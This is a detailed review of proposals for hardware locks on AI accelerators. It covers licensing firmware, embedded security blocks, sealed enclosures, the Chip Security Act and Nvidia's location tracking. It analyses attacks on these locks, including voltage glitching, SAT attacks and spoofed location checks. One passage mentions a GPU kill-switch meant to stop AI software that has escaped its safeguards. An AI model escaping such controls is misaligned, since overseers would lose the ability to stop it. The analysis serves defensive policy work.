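*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues more broadly that hardware verification offers a way out of the supposed trade-off between spreading AI widely and keeping it secure, because developers could prove claims about their systems without revealing sensitive information. This may well justify research on attestation, but it does not answer Rohlf's objection that an owner could break the lock and then keep using the chip without proving anything.

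Rohlf also argues that a lock offers no protection unless every GPU covered by the export controls has one, since buyers will choose chips without it. That is too strong, because unlocked chips would become scarcer and more expensive as older ones wore out, but the supply would be large over the next few years. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm TechInsights that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023 alone. A buyer who wanted 10,000 would need less than 0.3 percent of those, so updating most of the existing stock would still leave enough unlocked GPUs for that buyer.

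### The year that Petrie allowed

Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in about three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, the update could reach new and existing chips within twelve months, which would have been the spring of 2025. A version with better hardware protection would follow in two to four years. The license format would stay the same, so the regulator could keep its approval process when the hardware changed. CNAS had been more cautious, estimating that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build a version with adequate hardware security.

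No chipmaker appears to have released such an update in the two and a half years since Petrie's paper. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., September 2025) lists offline licensing among the hardware controls for a proposed "pause button" for AI training. It acknowledges that some of its mechanisms were not ready to deploy, particularly those that involve hardware changes.

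The estimate of the engineering time could still be right, since no chipmaker is known to have tried. Nvidia's mining limiter lends the estimate some support. Petrie thinks a license check would probably be simpler than the limiter because it doesn't have to recognize workloads, and Nvidia was shipping cards with a stricter limiter less than three months after the first launch. But the limiter failed within three weeks because of Nvidia's own mistake, and it only had to slow down one kind of program. Nvidia's engineers could probably find out quickly whether an H100 can halt its busy compute cores on command and how many spare fuses it has, and the answers might rule out the design.

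Giving a chipmaker a reason to start was harder. Petrie expected the reward to be permission to sell chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department commit in advance to granting this access to companies that built the required features. Without such a reward, a chipmaker would pay to develop a feature that makes its product less attractive and could lock out honest customers if it failed. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a LessWrong essay, describes the same difficulty in hardware security generally, where projects need a lot of funding and may not generate much revenue.

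Lawmakers have mostly asked chipmakers for something other than offline licensing. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025 would require "chip security mechanisms" on advanced AI chips before export, which might include regular location checks. These checks would let the government locate a chip but not turn it off.

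The delay has reduced what an update could achieve. Its advantage over new hardware was that it could reach accelerators already in data centers. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator has a working life of around three years. If so, many of the H100s in use when Petrie wrote are now close to retirement. Chipmakers have meanwhile sold several more years' worth of accelerators without a license check. An update released now would also have to support those newer models, and the chipmaker would have to determine whether each model's firmware can stop the chip.

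## Security blocks and sealed enclosures: designs for future accelerators

A firmware update can use only the circuits an accelerator already contains, and outsiders do not know whether those circuits can stop a busy chip. Engineers designing a new accelerator can add the missing circuits. The embedded off-switch design places thousands of small locks among the compute cores. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) leave the accelerator largely unchanged and seal it in a case with a second processor that controls it.

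### Thousands of small locks

In the firmware design of *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, one processor checks authorization for the whole chip, so an owner who defeats that check can use the chip without authorization. Petrie proposed the embedded off-switch in September 2025 to remove this single point of failure. Each chip would contain thousands of separate circuits called security blocks. Each block would have a random-number generator, a signature checker, a counter for its usage allowance, and circuitry that performs a small operation the chip needs to function.

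1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the block does no work.
2. The block generates a 128-bit nonce. Other logic on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and hands them to the owner.
3. The owner sends them to the license issuer, who signs a license for each nonce.
4. The block checks the license against a public key wired into the circuit and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
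5. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops.

The work a security block does can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of an address and sends the data left or right. Designers can put such switches where signals have time to spare, so they don't slow the chip. They can also place the switch's transistors right beside the ones that check the license, so that anyone cutting into the license circuitry risks breaking the switch. The logic that collects the nonces needs little protection, because each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted.

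The blocks take up little room on the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

Petrie's total of 36 × 10¹² licenses also fits ten thousand blocks per chip, but is ten times too high for the thousand he gives there. Even with that many licenses, the chance that any two nonces match is about two in a trillion.

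The traffic is a bigger practical problem. A company with 10,000 of these chips would need 200 million signatures a day, or about 2,300 a second. Each chip would send 160 kilobytes of nonces each time. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes is closer to what a chip with a thousand blocks would send. He acknowledges that operators of isolated data centers may worry about secrets leaving with the nonces. Inspecting the traffic would not reassure them much, because random numbers look the same as encrypted data.

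### Whether an attacker has to defeat them all

Defenders usually have to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Petrie argues that the off-switch reverses this, because the attacker has to get past every block without damaging the work it does. If an attack defeats one block with probability *p*, and the blocks fail independently, it opens all *n* of them with probability *pⁿ*. An attack that works 999 times in 1,000 would open 10,000 blocks with probability

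0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005.

If instead all the blocks share one flaw, and the attack on that flaw works 999 times in 1,000, the probability is 0.999.

Real blocks would fall somewhere in between, and shared flaws would matter most. Even a 1 percent chance that somebody finds a shared flaw gives the attacker a 1 percent chance of opening the chip, about two hundred times the chance if the blocks were independent.

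The security blocks on a chip would naturally share one layout. If a mistake in the signature circuit made it accept a signature of all zeros, every block on every chip of that model would accept it. Petrie suggests using several layouts and several signature algorithms on each chip. The blocks also share a public key. Petrie would change the key from batch to batch, but he also wants it wired into the circuit, so each new key would require changing at least one of the masks used to print the chip.

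The blocks also share a power supply and clocks. Petrie notes that disturbing the voltage is unreliable against one circuit, and expects it to be far harder against thousands of separate ones. But a dip in the supply can reach all the blocks at once. Suppose a dip fools any given block once in 300 tries, and each try takes three seconds, roughly as on AMD's servers. Fooling one block then takes 15 minutes on average. Fooling ten thousand takes about two and a half hours, only ten times as long, because each dip acts on all of them.

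This assumes that blocks already fooled keep their false allowance while the attacker works on the rest. Petrie proposes detectors that would wipe the allowance when they sense a disturbance, and a crash that forced the chip to power off would wipe it too. The attacker would then have to fool every block at once, and at those odds would almost certainly fail. Protection against this attack therefore depends more on the detectors than on the number of blocks, and the detectors, like the blocks, are copies of one circuit.

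Ordinary manufacturing creates a further weakness. Chipmakers often sell chips with a few defective cores switched off, and the software uses the others. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker must defeat every block and in another that he must defeat only a majority, which would be much easier.

| Chance of defeating one block | All 100 blocks in a core | All 1,000 blocks on shared paths | All 10,000 blocks |
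|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On a chip with 100 cores and 100 blocks in each, the attack that works 999 times in 1,000 would open about 90 cores, leaving the owner with a chip still worth using. The designer therefore needs many blocks on the parts that every core uses, such as the connections to memory. With a thousand blocks there, the same attack would open only 37 percent of the chips, but an owner of 10,000 chips would still have about 3,700 to use. Petrie does call for an audit of the layout to confirm that several blocks guard every path, but mainly to stop owners from rewriting their programs to avoid them.

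The design is strongest against physical editing. Petrie points out that the features on the newest chips are smaller than most focused ion beam machines can resolve. If a machine could still edit one block every ten minutes, editing 10,000 blocks on a chip would take 1,667 hours, or about ten weeks of continuous work. Unlocking 10,000 chips this way would occupy 1,900 machines for a year.

### Blocks that make different assumptions

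An unexpected weakness in one kind of block would matter less if the chip also needed other kinds. Petrie sketches three alternatives, each of which does without something the main design relies on.

The first design has no random-number generator, because it is hard to verify that such a generator is random. Instead, each block makes its nonce from its own identity number and a count of the licenses it has used, stored in bits that can be written only once. The blocks would probably share one high-voltage supply for writing these bits. An owner who disabled that supply might freeze the count in every block at once, unless each block confirmed that the new bit had changed before allowing any work.

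The second variant avoids public-key cryptography, which a future quantum computer might break. Each block shares a secret 256-bit key with the issuer, who uses it to answer the block's random nonce. Because the chip now contains secrets, Petrie wants a different key in every block, and the issuer has to keep a copy of each one. For a million chips with 10,000 such blocks each, the list of keys would take up about 320 gigabytes, and anyone who stole a copy could license any of the chips.

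The third uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into the block and gives the issuer a copy. The block's nonce picks 50 positions, and a valid license has to contain the bits at those positions. Each license reveals up to 50 bits to the owner, so Petrie assumes monthly licenses, with about 100 in five years. By then the owner knows at most half the bits. To forge a license, the owner has to guess about 25 of the 50, which takes roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year with a delay of one second per attempt.

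The estimate doesn't account for an owner waiting for an easy nonce. If he can request a new one every second, about one in 2,100 will contain 13 unknown bits or fewer, so he will wait 36 minutes on average. Trying every combination of 13 bits then takes at most 2.3 hours, so the attack takes about three hours instead of a year. Drawing a new nonce after each wrong guess would raise that to several weeks at most. It would be better to keep the same nonce until a valid license arrives, even across restarts, or to allow only a few new ones a day.

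This weakness alone would not unlock the chip, because the other kinds of block would still be locked. Mixing the variants therefore helps the issuer, as Petrie intends, but it also makes the chip less reliable for an honest owner, who needs every kind to work.

### What logic locking learned the hard way

Researchers have been building circuits that need a key since well before anyone proposed licensing accelerators. They wanted to protect chip designers from their own manufacturers, because a company that pays another firm to make its chips has to hand over the design, and the firm could make extra copies to sell. Under logic locking, the designer adds gates that take a key as an extra input and loads the key into the chips after manufacture. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) gives the formal condition that, with the right key *K*, the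 locked circuit *F_L* and the original circuit *F* satisfy *F_L*(*X*, *K*) = *F*(*X*) for every input *X*.

*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) reports that researchers mostly judged logic-locking schemes informally for several years, and it calls the attack that ended this period a watershed. Subramanyan and colleagues published this attack, known as the SAT attack, in 2015. It is named after programs that solve the satisfiability problem, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. *A Comprehensive Test Pattern Generation Approach Exploiting SAT Attack for Logic Locking* (2022) reports that the attack broke all the earlier approaches.

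The attacker needs the layout of the locked circuit and one working chip. *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* (2019) assumes that he gets the layout by taking a chip apart or from a dishonest factory. His program makes two copies of the locked circuit, gives them different keys, and searches for an input on which their outputs differ. He feeds that input to the working chip to get the correct output, and rules out every key that produces a different one. He repeats this until all the remaining keys produce the same output for every input, at which point any of them works.

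A circuit with two key bits shows why this is fast. Its output is ((*a* XOR *k*₁) AND *b*) XOR *k*₂, and the correct key is *k*₁ = 0, *k*₂ = 0.

| Key (*k*₁, *k*₂) | Output for *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | Output for *a* = 0, *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The working chip outputs 1 for the first input, which rules out the second and third keys. It outputs 0 for the second input, which rules out the last. If each input removed half of the remaining keys, 128 inputs would be enough to find a 128-bit key, instead of 2¹²⁸ guesses.

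Defenders responded with circuits in which each input rules out very few keys. *Encrypt Flip-Flop* (2018) describes two of these, SARLock and Anti-SAT, and the attacks that soon got around them. Some of those attacks find the added circuit and work around it without ever learning the key. A chip with the wrong key also works almost perfectly, because if each input rules out only one wrong key, all the other wrong keys give the right output for that input. *Late Breaking Results* (2024) reports that the SAT attack was still a standard test for new schemes.

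The attack does not threaten Petrie's main design, because it recovers a fixed key that keeps working, whereas a security block requires a different license for each nonce. Observing a licensed chip also reveals nothing useful about the issuer's private key. The variant without cryptography is closer to logic locking, because every license reveals part of a fixed secret.

The attacks that bypass the lock are more relevant. An accelerator's owner would have working chips, and others to take apart. In a security block, the part that checks the license has to send a signal telling the switch whether to work, and an attacker who could force that one signal would not need a valid signature. Placing the transistors close together makes the signal harder to force, but the two functions remain separate. The history of logic locking is a reason to distrust a lock that only its designers have examined,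 and no one has yet published an attack on a security block or a chip that contains one.

### A guard inside the case

A flexHEG design keeps the license check out of the accelerator's own circuits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure around the accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world, where it can inspect, encrypt or block incoming and outgoing data. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

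Besides enforcing licenses, the processor could count the operations in a training run and certify that the total was below a limit, without revealing anything else about the run. Its open design would let rival countries inspect it, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think it would help most with international agreements.

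*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design whose rules can change after the chips are sold, unlike those of a basic embedded off-switch. Each license would specify the oldest firmware version it accepts, and the guarantee processor would stop the accelerator if the license expired or the processor's own firmware was too old. An owner could therefore delay an unwelcome update only until the license expired. Because this would let a regulator impose almost any rule, Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent fallback version with mild restrictions that nobody could revoke. However, a security flaw in the fallback would remain unless the owners chose to fix it.

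How firmly the security processor controls the accelerator depends on where it is located. If it were on the accelerator's own chip, an owner could hardly interfere with its signals. If it were a separate part, outsiders could inspect it more easily, but a smuggler might divert accelerators before the factory installed it. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions pairing each accelerator cryptographically with its security processor, so that the accelerator would not run without that particular processor.

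The parts could also go into existing servers. Petrie and Aarne favor replacing the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Each accelerator would then need the guarded card to exchange data with distant ones. This limits the license, because in Nvidia's NVL72 system the 72 accelerators in a rack communicate over NVLink and use the network cards only to reach other racks. If the license lapsed, the owner would lose the large cluster but keep separate 72-accelerator machines. That would hamper a large training run but not prevent the owner from running a finished model.

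### Making the case matter to the owner

Erasing keys, as IBM's coprocessor does, would not trouble an owner who only wants to compute, so the tamper response has to ruin the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne list three ways:

- capacitors that discharge a destructive voltage into the chip
- thousands or millions of one-time-writable bits spread through the chip, which stop it from working once an alarm sets them
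- nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy parts of the chip

Only the first looks easy to add to existing accelerators. The second is closest in approach to the security blocks and, like them, needs a new chip design.

Another possible design is an enclosure that needs no battery. It would derive a secret key from tiny irregularities in its walls, so drilling into it would destroy the key. The accelerator would need the key to decrypt its firmware. But an owner who obtained the decrypted firmware once could use it on every device, and a single employee of the chipmaker could leak it.

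In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could defeat the best existing enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, at an unknown cost per device, so an enclosure may only slow a state's attack. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be simpler and quicker to build, and sufficient where inspectors can visit.

### Heat, repairs and price

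| | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG with a sealed enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hardware | About 0.5% of the chip's transistors | A processor, an enclosure, sensors and usually a battery |
| Cooling | As before | Heat has to cross the enclosure |
| Repair | Replace the chip as usual | Opening the case may destroy its contents |
| Accelerators already sold | Cannot be converted | Some could take retrofitted parts |

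Heat is a far bigger problem here than for IBM's card, since Petrie and Aarne give 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. Petrie and colleagues worked out the simplest case in 2024, a copper wall two centimeters thick around a 700-watt chip with an area of 820 square millimeters. With heat flow *Q*, thickness *L*, area *A* and conductivity *k*, the temperature difference across the wall is

Δ*T* = *QL* / (*Ak*) = (700 × 0.02) / (0.00082 × 401) ≈ 43 °C.

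If the outside stays at 20 °C, the chip runs at a comfortable 63 °C or so. At 1,200 watts from the same area, the chip would be 73 °C hotter than the outside and reach 93 °C. The calculation leaves out the layer of sensors that real enclosures also need. Liquid cooling looks more promising. The liquid could circulate inside the case and pass its heat to a second circuit at the wall, so that no pipe from outside led to the chip.

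Repairs may be the harder problem. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Hardware caused most of the unplanned interruptions. An enclosure around several accelerators is easier to build than one around each chip, but a single failure then affects the whole group. If each accelerator had an independent 5 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure that year would be 34 percent in an enclosure of eight and 97 percent in an enclosure of 72. The operator could include spare accelerators and leave the enclosure sealed when one fails. This is simpler in a rack where every accelerator connects through central switches than in a grid like Google's, where a failed accelerator disrupts the routes around it.

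Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent to satisfy a regulation and 20 percent with strong political backing. On a $30,000 accelerator, those increases would be $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. Nobody has published the price of a finished enclosure to compare with these figures. Encrypting the accelerator's connections would use additional power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the computation needed for encryption is equivalent to about 0.5 percent of an H100's computing capacity for its link to the host, 3 percent for NVLink and 11 percent for its memory.

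Developing a complete flexHEG system would cost an estimated $10 million to $100 million. The tamper-evident enclosure and the guarantee processor account for 14 to 54 person-years of the planned work, and much of the rest is verifying what a workload does. A license that simply stops the chip doesn't require that verification, so it would need less development.

### Years before the locks outnumber the old chips

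Either design would take years to deploy if built into the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years. They allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development, based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The whole process would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in October 2026, the locked chips would take over between mid-2030 and late 2034.

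Until then, buyers can still get unlocked accelerators, and older ones remain useful for less demanding work. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for deployment by 2027 because companies are building so many data centers before 2030. They thought retrofitted parts or firmware might arrive in two to four years if fitting them proved straightforward. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, still described hardware lead times as a central unsolved problem.

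### When the licenses do not arrive

A chip that stops by default will sometimes stop for an honest owner, for example when a cable is cut. Petrie suggests licenses lasting several days, which would cover short outages but also help dishonest owners. An owner who is allowed to hold *d* days' worth of licenses and tops them up daily can keep computing through an outage of about *d* − 1 days, or for up to *d* days after the issuer cuts the owner off.

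The worst case is a storm that cuts both the power and the network, because every block then needs an answer to a new nonce before it can work. For isolated data centers, Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licenses through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so that nothing can leak out. This works for licenses that use serial numbers but not for those that use nonces, because the nonces have to leave the building. Petrie's variant with a stored count would let an owner keep licenses on site for emergencies, but only if the chip had no blocks of the other kinds.

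When a license expires, slowing the chip down would be gentler than stopping it. O'Gara and colleagues allow for this, as does *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) in a discussion of places without a permanent connection. However, anyone could then use the remaining speed without a license. If chips kept 10 percent of their speed, an owner with 10,000 unlicensed accelerators would have the equivalent of 1,000 licensed ones indefinitely.

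Faults in the security blocks are a separate cause of false shutdowns, and the embedded off-switch's many blocks make such faults more likely. If each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips will have a failed block. At one in 100,000, nearly 10 percent will. Petrie expects chipmakers to manage these faults as they do in other circuits. One usual method is to switch off the faulty core and use the rest, but the more faults a chip tolerates, the fewer blocks an attacker has to defeat.

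The damage from a false alarm in a sealed enclosure is permanent. If sensors wrongly destroyed 1 percent of accelerators each year, the owner of 10,000 would lose $3 million a year. Over three years, the loss would reach about 3 percent of the fleet's value, more than the 1 to 2 percent increase in cost that Petrie and Aarne think ordinary buyers would accept. A dead battery could have the same result, since the flexHEG *Memo* includes designs that destroy the chip when the power fails, to stop an attacker from disconnecting the sensors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would keep the alarm separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could set it off remotely and destroy a whole fleet.

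### What anyone has built

No published work describes a chip with embedded security blocks. Petrie takes his size figures from published designs for the individual parts, and his arguments about resistance to attack are untested. The small area is believable because it depends on simple arithmetic and well-known circuits. A test chip is most needed to check the claim that attackers would have to defeat thousands of blocks separately.

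In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a FlexHEG proof of concept from ordinary parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet the security requirements. By 2025 there was also a FlexHEG prototype that measured an accelerator's power use in fine detail, which helps to check what the chip is doing but does not stop the chip from doing it.

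The enclosure's sensors and its destructive response have been tested separately. One way to detect an intrusion is to fill the case with radio waves and watch for changes in the echoes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might build a copy of the enclosure to learn how the sensor reacts, a possibility that the original 2022 proposal for this method had set aside. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a LessWrong post advertising its vacancies, jonathan h writes that the product prevents nanometer-scale modifications, but the post gives no test results.

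*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk given at BSides Las Vegas in August 2025, describes eight tests of commercial explosives on Nvidia P100 accelerators. Some shattered the chip, while others left it intact or had no clear effect. Licensed specialists carried out the tests under permits. The speaker left connecting the explosives to a tamper sensor and certifying them as safe to ship and handle to future work. Data center operators seem unlikely to accept the method soon.

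Students at Princeton took a different approach. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a module that disables or slows a GPU when it receives a 64-byte authenticated message from an outside monitor. The module is meant to stop AI software that has escaped its other safeguards. It would be no better than any other "off" signal against the GPU's owner. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026) studies limits on AI performance within the chip's internal architecture. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July 2026, cites both Malek's thesis and Petrie's designs.

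The 2024 memo forecast compelling prototypes of the whole flexHEG system by the end of 2025, given a concerted effort. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who came up with the concept, has since divided the question of its feasibility into six smaller problems, and he acknowledges in a recorded talk, *flexHEG*, that not all of them have complete solutions. No published prototype yet combines an intrusion sensor, a guarantee processor and a way to disable the chip on a current data-center accelerator. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described chips that need a license to run as a proposal.

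## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location tracking, 2025–2026

The Chip Security Act, the bill closest to becoming law, would require a way to check where exported AI chips have gone. Nvidia has built software for the same purpose. Neither would stop a chip from working, and Congress has so far not sought usage licenses that can expire. Location checks still matter for such licenses, because an issuer has to know who holds a chip before deciding whether to renew its license.

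### How the bill lost its opening for a shutdown

The *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Companies with an export license, which permits shipment but has no effect on the chip itself, would have to report credible signs that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

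The Senate text also required Commerce to study stronger measures within a year, including ways of checking a chip's workload and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Commerce then had two years to require any measures it judged appropriate. It could have mandated remote shutdown or usage licenses without another vote in Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute from July, removed the study of modifying chips. It also added a clause providing that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause remained in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga,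 the House sponsor, filed on 28 June 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defense bill.

| | Senate text, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted it |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Reporting of suspicious cases | Mandatory | At Commerce's discretion |
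| Study of stronger measures | Within one year, including ways to alter illicit chips | Within two years, with no mention of altering chips |
| Adopting stronger measures | Mandatory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional |

The Act therefore requires a way to locate or account for chips, but not a way to disable them. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the House committee's version ensures that the mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The June wording is weaker. Although it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, it does not forbid one, so Commerce might still try to make a lock a condition of an export license under its existing powers. It would have a hard time citing this Act in support.

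The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the defense bill. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reports that the Act and two companion bills had changed only minimally. As of 3 December, Congress had not released the final text or passed the defense bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

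If the president signed the Chip Security Act on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to impose the basic requirement. Stronger measures might not arrive until the end of 2030, when an accelerator exported today might already be retired. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to this four-year wait, and notes that Commerce could act before the deadlines.

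### Four ways to comply

The June amendment accepts four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements that no chip is missing, from an American company that controls the chips or from another body that Commerce considers reliable
- ping-based location checks, in which a trusted server contacts the chip
- other mechanisms that can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

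The second kind, which the amendment calls "attestations", consists of statements by people and is unrelated to a chip's signed report. Only the ping necessarily involves the chip. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government $12 million over 2026–2031, mostly for ten more employees at the Commerce Department.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Act, sees this flexibility as a strength because chipmakers could use any feasible method. Rehman reads the committee's version as leaving the choice to Commerce. The June amendment lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could accept a large American cloud company's assurances but require pings from a new distributor in Southeast Asia.

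An audit can detect missing chips without checking every one. If 500 of a company's 10,000 accelerators have disappeared, an inspector who checks for 100 chosen at random has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 have disappeared, the chance falls to about 39 percent. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could borrow the missing chips back for the day.

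Both texts also ask Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with these mechanisms, which is roughly the incentive that CNAS and Petrie thought chipmakers would need before they built a license check. The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler who bought accelerators from an American reseller might get them without any mechanism.

### What a round trip proves

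A ping check relies on the speed of light. A landmark server at a known location sends the chip a fresh challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. If the round trip takes time *t*, the chip cannot be farther away than

*d* = *ct* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and a reply takes 10 milliseconds. The chip is then within 1,500 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 1,900 kilometers away, so the chip is not there. Signals in optical fiber travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometers.

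Because an owner can delay a chip's reply but not speed it up, a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves very little. A 30-millisecond reply could come from as far as 4,500 kilometers away, a range that includes Beijing, or over a congested line from the next building. Each millisecond the chip spends signing the reply also adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance.

Landmarks should therefore be close to the data centers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The institute's researchers thought the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so some of the landmarks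 may already exist. Satellite positioning would work less well, because its signals do not get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

The signature prevents an owner from using another computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for the chip. Forwarding the challenge to a smuggled chip in China would take too long. To fake the location, the owner would have to extract the key from each smuggled chip and sign the replies in Malaysia. This would be a form of forged attestation, which researchers have already achieved on Intel's processors.

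In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research center at Georgetown University, concluded that pings were also the cheapest of the Act's options, according to Infobae's account of an article in MIT Technology Review. The article considered pings the hardest option to evade. The cost finding is plausible because an audit needs a person on site every time, while a ping needs almost no labor once the software is in place.

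### Whether chipmakers could build it

Trade associations had argued that the technology was not ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and others asked the House committee for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the SIA, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

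The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the Act, replied that the associations had set an impossible condition by asking for proof at global scale before deployment, because only deployment could provide that proof. It also quoted Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop".

Nvidia seems to have given conflicting accounts of whether it could meet the location requirement. Former congressional staffers told Semafor that in 2025 the company had called the requirement impossible without entirely new technology, and easy to spoof even then (*He Wants This To Go Fast*, 2026, reposted by Freedom Bunker). Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor who worked with Nvidia on the technical questions, remembers its representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster acknowledges that they never put this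 in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked.

Nvidia later built such a tool, which weakened the claim that it was infeasible. The complaint about spoofing is more serious. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centers, but Google has no reason to falsify their locations, as a smuggler would. Nobody has published a test of location checks against an owner trying to defeat them with the resources of a smuggling network.

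### Fleet Intelligence

Reports in December 2025 described a location feature that Nvidia had shown privately in the preceding months. According to TRT World, it would be an optional software update. It would work first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was looking into support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, which include the H100 and its predecessor. That month Nvidia announced the product as Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring GPU performance across a company's data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the service could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

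The software combines readings from the GPU with the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said that it relied on the GPU's confidential-computing functions. The relevant function is presumably remote attestation, which would let Nvidia's servers identify the GPU they were timing. Confidential computing also protects customers' data, but that does not help locate the chip.

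The agent that collects the readings runs on the customer's computer. A customer cannot easily forge the GPU's signature but can block the agent or uninstall it. This hardly mattered while the service was optional, because the customers who installed it wanted to know where their chips were.

On 30 November 2026, three days before a Senate hearing on how Nvidia's chips had reached China, Nvidia made the software compulsory for certain overseas cloud providers specializing in AI. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these providers would have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

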